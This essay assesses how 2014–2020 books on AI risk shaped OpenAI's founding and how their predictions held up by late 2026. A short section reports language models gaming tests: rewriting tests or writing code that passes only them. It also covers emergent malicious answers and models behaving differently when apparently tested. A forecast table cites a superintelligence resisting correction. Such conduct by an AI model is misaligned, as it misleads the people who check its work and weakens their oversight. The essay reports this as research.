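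Open Philanthropy (2017) said most of the benefit of its grant to OpenAI would come from a partnership rather than from faster research. The foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help to oversee safety. If transformative AI arrived within twenty years, Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. These personal ties offer another explanation for the partnership, besides anything Karnofsky had read.

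In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that the real benefit to OpenAI was having a leading funder of safety research vouch for a company that was also trying to advance AI. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. His criticism has some force, since the foundation itself hoped that associating with a leading laboratory would give safety work more legitimacy, and the association could do the same for the laboratory.

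Safety research could also speed up the AI race. Christiano and Amodei worked on a method that used human feedback to teach a simulated robot to backflip, partly because they were concerned about superintelligence. The method later helped create ChatGPT, which drew enormous investment into AI.

On the other hand, many of OpenAI's researchers would probably have been doing similar work for Google or Facebook if OpenAI had not existed. When *Superintelligence* appeared, DeepMind was already trying to build AGI, and Google had already bought the company. The largest technology companies were also competing for the few people who understood deep learning. In early 2016 Brockman told Musk that one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, mostly in stock.

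The warnings also led to some attempts at restraint. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where Musk and Hassabis joined Bostrom and Russell on a panel about the likely results of human-level AI. The institute also lists a panel on technical research that included Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Shane Legg of DeepMind. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful project with similar values that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

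The rivalry continued after the joint panel at Asilomar. A year later, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and needed dramatic action. That December he said it needed billions of dollars a year. OpenAI set up a profit-making company in 2019 to raise such sums and took investment from Microsoft. Musk later founded xAI, which he acknowledged at the trial is also run for profit.

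There is strong evidence that fear of AI helped to create another competitor, because the founders said so in their emails. The evidence that Bostrom's book in particular contributed is much weaker. Altman had read it and repeated one of its main arguments three months before he proposed the laboratory, but he and Musk were also motivated by Google's lead, and the race would have continued without them.

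### Contact with governments and later recommendations

Musk testified that he also met President Obama in 2015 to explain his fears. This is his own account, given eleven years later, and it doesn't show that Obama changed any policy as a result.

Obama included *Life 3.0* among his favourite books of 2018. He had left office in January 2017, seven months before it was published, so it can't have affected what he did as president. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, recommended *The Alignment Problem* in 2021, two years after his company first invested in OpenAI. The book may have influenced how he thought about the technology he was buying, but it can't have influenced the original decision to invest.

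Ord has worked with the British government and the United Nations on existential risk, which gave his ideas a more direct path to officials than a place on a reading list would. But he had researched the subject at Oxford for years before *The Precipice* came out, so officials may have wanted his expertise whether or not they had read the book.

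## The books' claims against what AI became

We can now compare what AI companies have built with what the books led readers to expect. But the books' most important claims are about superintelligence, which nobody had built by December 2026.

| Claim | Where it appears | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will probably arrive before emulated human brains | *Superintelligence* | Borne out |
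| A system may achieve its stated goal in a way its makers did not want | *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible*, *The Alignment Problem* | Borne out, so far with limited harm |
| At the rate of progress in 2012, a program might beat the world champion at Go in about a decade | *Superintelligence* | Too slow |
| An AI that understands language as well as an adult will be able to do everything else, or very nearly | *Superintelligence* | Wrong so far |
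| By the time an AI understands human values, it may be too late to change its goals | *Superintelligence* | Wrong so far about the timing |
| One project could leave all its rivals far behind | *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* | Not seen, but untested for superintelligence |
| A superintelligence would resist correction and acquire resources | *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible*, *The Precipice* | Untested |

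### Dates

Bostrom was wary of predicting dates. He observed that since the 1940s people had often expected machines of human-level intelligence in about twenty years, and that the expected date had receded by one year each year. Twenty years suits a forecaster because it is soon enough to attract attention but leaves time for several breakthroughs. It may also be about as long as the rest of the forecaster's career, which limits the damage a wrong prediction can do to their reputation.

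Bostrom relied partly on a survey that he and Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked experts when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the median year by which each group of experts thought this had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of happening.

| Group | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
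| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| All four combined | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI specialists' first two dates match those of the most-cited authors, even though the specialists might seem the most biased group. However, 71 per cent of the most-cited authors did not reply. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which presents the results, also reports that respondents expected superintelligence less than thirty years after human-level AI and saw about a one-in-three chance that it would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Müller and Bostrom said in the invitation that the results would be used in *Superintelligence*. This may have put off people who thought the subject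 silly, although the two men especially urged anyone who considered the exercise futile to respond.

Epoch AI's tests of recent models on its own work suggest that human-level AI in this sense had not arrived by December 2026. This is consistent with the survey. If the chance rose evenly from 10 per cent in 2022 to 50 per cent in 2040, it would be about 19 per cent by 2026, so under the respondents' forecasts such a machine would probably not exist yet. A forecast of 2 per cent by 2026 would fit the outcome at least as well.

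Press coverage could also change the survey's dates. Alex, who profiled Bostrom for a magazine in 2014, reported that experts thought human-level AI could well arrive within fifty to sixty years. That is close to the date by which the survey put the chance at 90 per cent, but the date for an even chance was only 26 years away.

Bostrom based his forecast for Go on a trend, in a passage of *Superintelligence* that the blogger Terence Eden quotes in a *Book Review*. By 2012 the best Go programs played fast games like very strong amateurs, and they were improving by about one rank a year. Bostrom wrote that if this continued, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Bostrom had made his forecast conditional on the old rate of progress, which did not continue, so he was not plainly wrong. DeepMind added deep learning to the search methods that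 earlier programs used, and a trend drawn from those programs could not have included that.

Later forecasters made the same kind of mistake with much better data. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He had been more optimistic about AI's abilities than most, but his own forecasts still underestimated how fast it would improve.

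| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
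| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He wasn't sure that the faster progress of 2024 would last, and he misjudged how scores rise. With steady progress, going from 10 to 20 per cent is no bigger a step than going from 2 to 4 per cent, so a low score can quickly become a high one. Company leaders' predictions were more accurate. Anyone who had assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have forecast progress quite well.

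Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. This matters for Bostrom and Müller's survey because its definition concerns professions, and an AI can pass many tests and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

### A route the books did not describe

The superintelligence in these books is typically a program that rewrites itself, though *Superintelligence* also discusses copying human brains at length. Companies instead trained networks to predict the next word of human writing. In a book extract published in Fortune (2026), Robert Wright contrasts these models with the older expectation that people would have to deliberately build the connection between words and meanings into a machine. A language model works out its own system for representing meanings as its predictions improve. In a 2018 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton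 said that such a system has a great deal of linguistic knowledge, but "it wasn't put in by people".

Bostrom's first chapter praises neural networks, which became the main technology in later AI, for finding hidden patterns in data and learning from examples. But as Quillette notes, the key paper behind the GPT models appeared three years after his book.

He made a related prediction that has fared badly. He thought that anyone who built an AI with an adult's understanding of language would in all likelihood already have matched every other human ability, or be very close to doing so. Yudkowsky seems to have thought much the same. In 2010 he approved of a remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Millions of people were soon using chatbots that understood most English sentences but had no such power. For four years, companies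 sold language models that were useful but had glaring weaknesses. Neither man had described such a period, though a defender could answer that four years is still a short step.

Bostrom's categories have lasted better than his picture of the machine. Quillette matches ChatGPT to his oracle, which answers questions, and the customised versions that OpenAI released in November 2023 to his genie, because they could be linked to actions. However, the books express great concern about how to confine such a system. Tegmark's fictional Omega Team keeps Prometheus off the internet and tells nobody it exists, whereas OpenAI put ChatGPT on a public website. Real systems never had to persuade anyone to release them, because their makers had commercial reasons to do so. These systems were far weaker than a superintelligence, and the companies might have been more careful with a stronger one, but they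 now routinely release each new model.

Eden also credits Bostrom with correctly warning that an untrustworthy oracle could manipulate people through subtle messages. Eden thinks this is already happening, though he blames the makers' preference for flattery, not any motive in the machines. The warning fits only partly, since Bostrom feared an oracle that manipulated people to gain power, while chatbots flatter users because training rewarded answers that people liked.

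### Speed and rivals

Timing a takeoff requires deciding when AI reached human level, which is hard because its abilities are uneven. In mathematics, at least, progress has been very fast. Williams (2026) describes the sequence in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

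If mathematics were the only ability that mattered, this would look like Bostrom's "moderate takeoff," which lasts months or years. But the mechanism differs from Good's intelligence explosion because large companies were improving the models with AI's help, not leaving a program to rewrite itself. Williams says a crucial question is whether today's models can speed up AI progress. He suggests that proving the Riemann hypothesis may resemble the mathematical work needed to improve AI models. If so, progress could speed up, but he adds that nobody knows.

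*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a rapid takeoff by a group of forecasters, has been fairly accurate so far. It describes a very fast approach to AGI, and Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as quickly. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. This is good evidence about the pace of progress towards AGI, but not about the pace afterwards, which matters most for Bostrom's argument.

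The idea of a single winner looks weaker. In November 2026 the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. They were close in mathematics too. When OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were already working on a rival proof, and two months later they announced a stronger result. But similar public models do not rule out a large private lead. Anthropic has reported mathematical results from an unreleased research version of Claude. A small lead could also grow if one company automated its research first.

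Bostrom also suggested that investors might bid up the price of computers as digital minds came to use more of the world's capacity. Eden counts this as a successful prediction. Higher prices are also slight evidence against a fast takeoff, because Bostrom expected low recalcitrance partly on the grounds that a project could buy more hardware, which is harder when every rival is buying too.

### Understanding human wishes and acting on them

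Many readers remember *Superintelligence* for machines that follow instructions so literally that they cause disaster. In 2014 Bostrom told Alex that it would be hopeless to write rules for everything people care about. A machine forbidden to let any human come to harm might prevent people from being born, or seal everyone up and keep them alive artificially. He said that any written rule leaves room for interpretation. But a language model usually interprets a sentence much as its writer meant it.

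Matthew Barnett thought this should change people's minds about alignment. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, addressed MIRI's researchers, whose thinking Bostrom had drawn on. His argument depends on separating three achievements:

- Understanding means that a system can work out what people value. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to manage this.
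- Specification means that people have a usable test of how good an outcome is, and the test gives roughly the answers an ordinary person would.
- Motivation means that the system tries to bring about the outcomes that pass the test.

Barnett claimed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, came close to solving the specification problem, because anyone could describe an outcome, ask whether it was good, and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the answer.

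He also collected evidence that MIRI had expected specification to be hard. Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI and explained that Mickey's instruction leaves out other things Mickey cares about.

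MIRI's researchers replied that they had always considered motivation the main difficulty. A research agenda that MIRI published in 2017 partly supports them. It warns that a system able to figure out its makers' intentions must also be built to pursue them, and cites Bostrom's book on the point. It also suggests that a machine might learn values from data, as a network learns to recognise cats, but presents this as an unsolved problem. Barnett therefore seems right that MIRI expected trouble with both specification and motivation.

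A stronger reply is that judgment good enough for everyday questions may not be good enough for a powerful machine, which can consider many more plans. Suppose a model rates plans well, except that one in 10,000 is terrible and is rated above all the good ones. An assistant that considers ten plans has a 0.1 per cent chance of coming across such a plan. A system that searches through 100,000 will almost certainly find one, and will choose it because it has the highest rating.

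Others objected that a machine could always have consulted human judgement by telephoning someone, and that nobody thought this solved alignment. The comparison is not quite fair, because a person on the telephone is slow and knows little about the decision. A language model's grasp of human values can be part of the same system that makes the plan, which gives engineers at least a starting point for aligning it.

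A year later Barnett restated the argument more carefully, because many readers had taken him to mean only that language models understand English. He said that around 2015, people who worried about AI commonly expected that a general AI would be given a specific goal and would pursue it to a harmful extreme. He argued that this fear was misplaced for language models, because they usually do what their users intend.

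Barnett's narrower conclusion is correct, and it applies to *Superintelligence* as well as MIRI. Bostrom feared that an AI would grasp a concept like happiness only after it had another goal to protect, but language models learned the concept while developers could still freely retrain them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to have such language skills before it could match people in general science. Soares also accepted that language models are not subject to one possible argument for danger, that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI with little exposure to people.

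None of this settles what a much more capable model would be motivated to do. A page by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute lists two separate problems, making an AI learn human goals and making it adopt them. The first now looks much easier than it did in 2014, but progress on it doesn't guarantee progress on the second.

The dispute has continued, with less patience on both sides. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's later book and complain that people who fear AI have no standard argument for critics to answer. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, their own AI company, so they are hardly neutral. "Unfalsifiable" is too strong a word for the books of 2014 to 2020, since events refuted several of their claims, but the claims about superintelligence are very hard to test before someone builds one.

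### Goals nobody chose

Training still produces behaviour that developers did not ask for. Language models now provide many examples similar to the boat that circled for points. When asked to write a program that passes a set of tests, some have altered the tests or written code that works only on those tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. Bostrom and Russell described this kind of failure, but its cause differs from the one in stories about literal-minded machines. The model can often explain what the user wanted, so better understanding alone would not fix the problem.

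Researchers have also found that a language model trained to write insecure code without warning the user sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Bostrom's thought experiments mostly concern badly stated goals, but here nobody stated a malicious goal, and the behaviour spread from a much smaller fault. Some models also act differently when they appear to be undergoing a test, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence.

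These failures support the claim that developers can't reliably choose what a system will pursue. They don't show that trained systems settle on one lasting goal and protect it by any means, as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser does. A model that cheats on a programming test may have learned a tendency to cheat without having any larger goal.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bostrom's book includes the story, which Yudkowsky had told earlier, of an AI that turns the solar system into computing equipment to settle the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Because of the story, many people paid special attention when Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the hypothesis.

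The work took months and several steps. In an earlier attempt, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, which says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of these zeros do, and Claude raised this minimum to 67.2 per cent. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker version, which human experts had managed to work through. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search for the full proof from a simpler mathematical setting, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

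Hardly anyone had expected it so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the announcement to a private company revealing a huge stock of enriched uranium. Williams considers that reading possible, but also suggests that the skill needed for the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

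Bostrom's example concerns a superintelligence whose final goal is to settle the hypothesis and which has no reason to limit the resources it uses, not every machine able to prove it. Claude was working on a task with a mathematician, and the task ended with the proof. Bostrom's conditions were never met, so the solar system's survival is no evidence against his argument. The case does count against the assumption that an AI with this much mathematical ability would have to be a superintelligence in other respects. Bostrom had allowed for this. *Superintelligence 8* summarises his view that AI systems might have very different profiles of skills.

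The proof's value as a canary depends on how likely it would have been if AI were good at little besides mathematics. Suppose someone thought there was a 20 per cent chance that dangerously general AI was near. If the proof had a 90 per cent chance of appearing by now in that case and a 45 per cent chance otherwise, the news should raise the estimate to 33 per cent, which is a real increase but far from conclusive.

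Bostrom also feared that people would have to trust an oracle's answers. They didn't have to trust this proof, because it was written in Lean, a language in which a simple program can catch any false step. Alpöge released about 17 million lines with no ordinary paper to explain them, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs by the next day. Most important questions have no such checker, so a government that asked an AI for an economic policy would still have to judge the answer for itself.

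### What the authors think now

When his book came out, Bostrom was already reluctant to become its defender. He told Alex that people who campaign for a cause end up spending their lives defending old work, and that at 41 he still hoped to contribute to new research. In September 2025, he told the London Standard that he was impressed by the speed of recent progress and that the world seemed on track towards AGI. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports the interview, and Al-Sibai notes how much more hopeful Bostrom had become. Bostrom said that completely reorganising society could be good, and described the goal as "full unemployment", with people finding dignity in things other than work.

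He has not withdrawn the warning. He still lists alignment as a challenge, along with preventing people from using AI for evil, respecting any moral status that digital minds may have, and making sure a superintelligence gets along with any others that may already exist elsewhere in the universe. Asked whether AI was still a bigger threat than climate change, as he had said in 2019, he avoided a direct answer and said civilisation might destroy itself in some other way before it could risk building superintelligence.

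Tegmark's institute and Ord now want to halt work on superintelligence. Russell expected the field to turn away from large networks, but it has not, and his own recent work on assistance games uses deep learning. Christian's forecast that progress would come through systems much like those of 2021 has held up best, though his confidence that researchers could align them looks less well founded.
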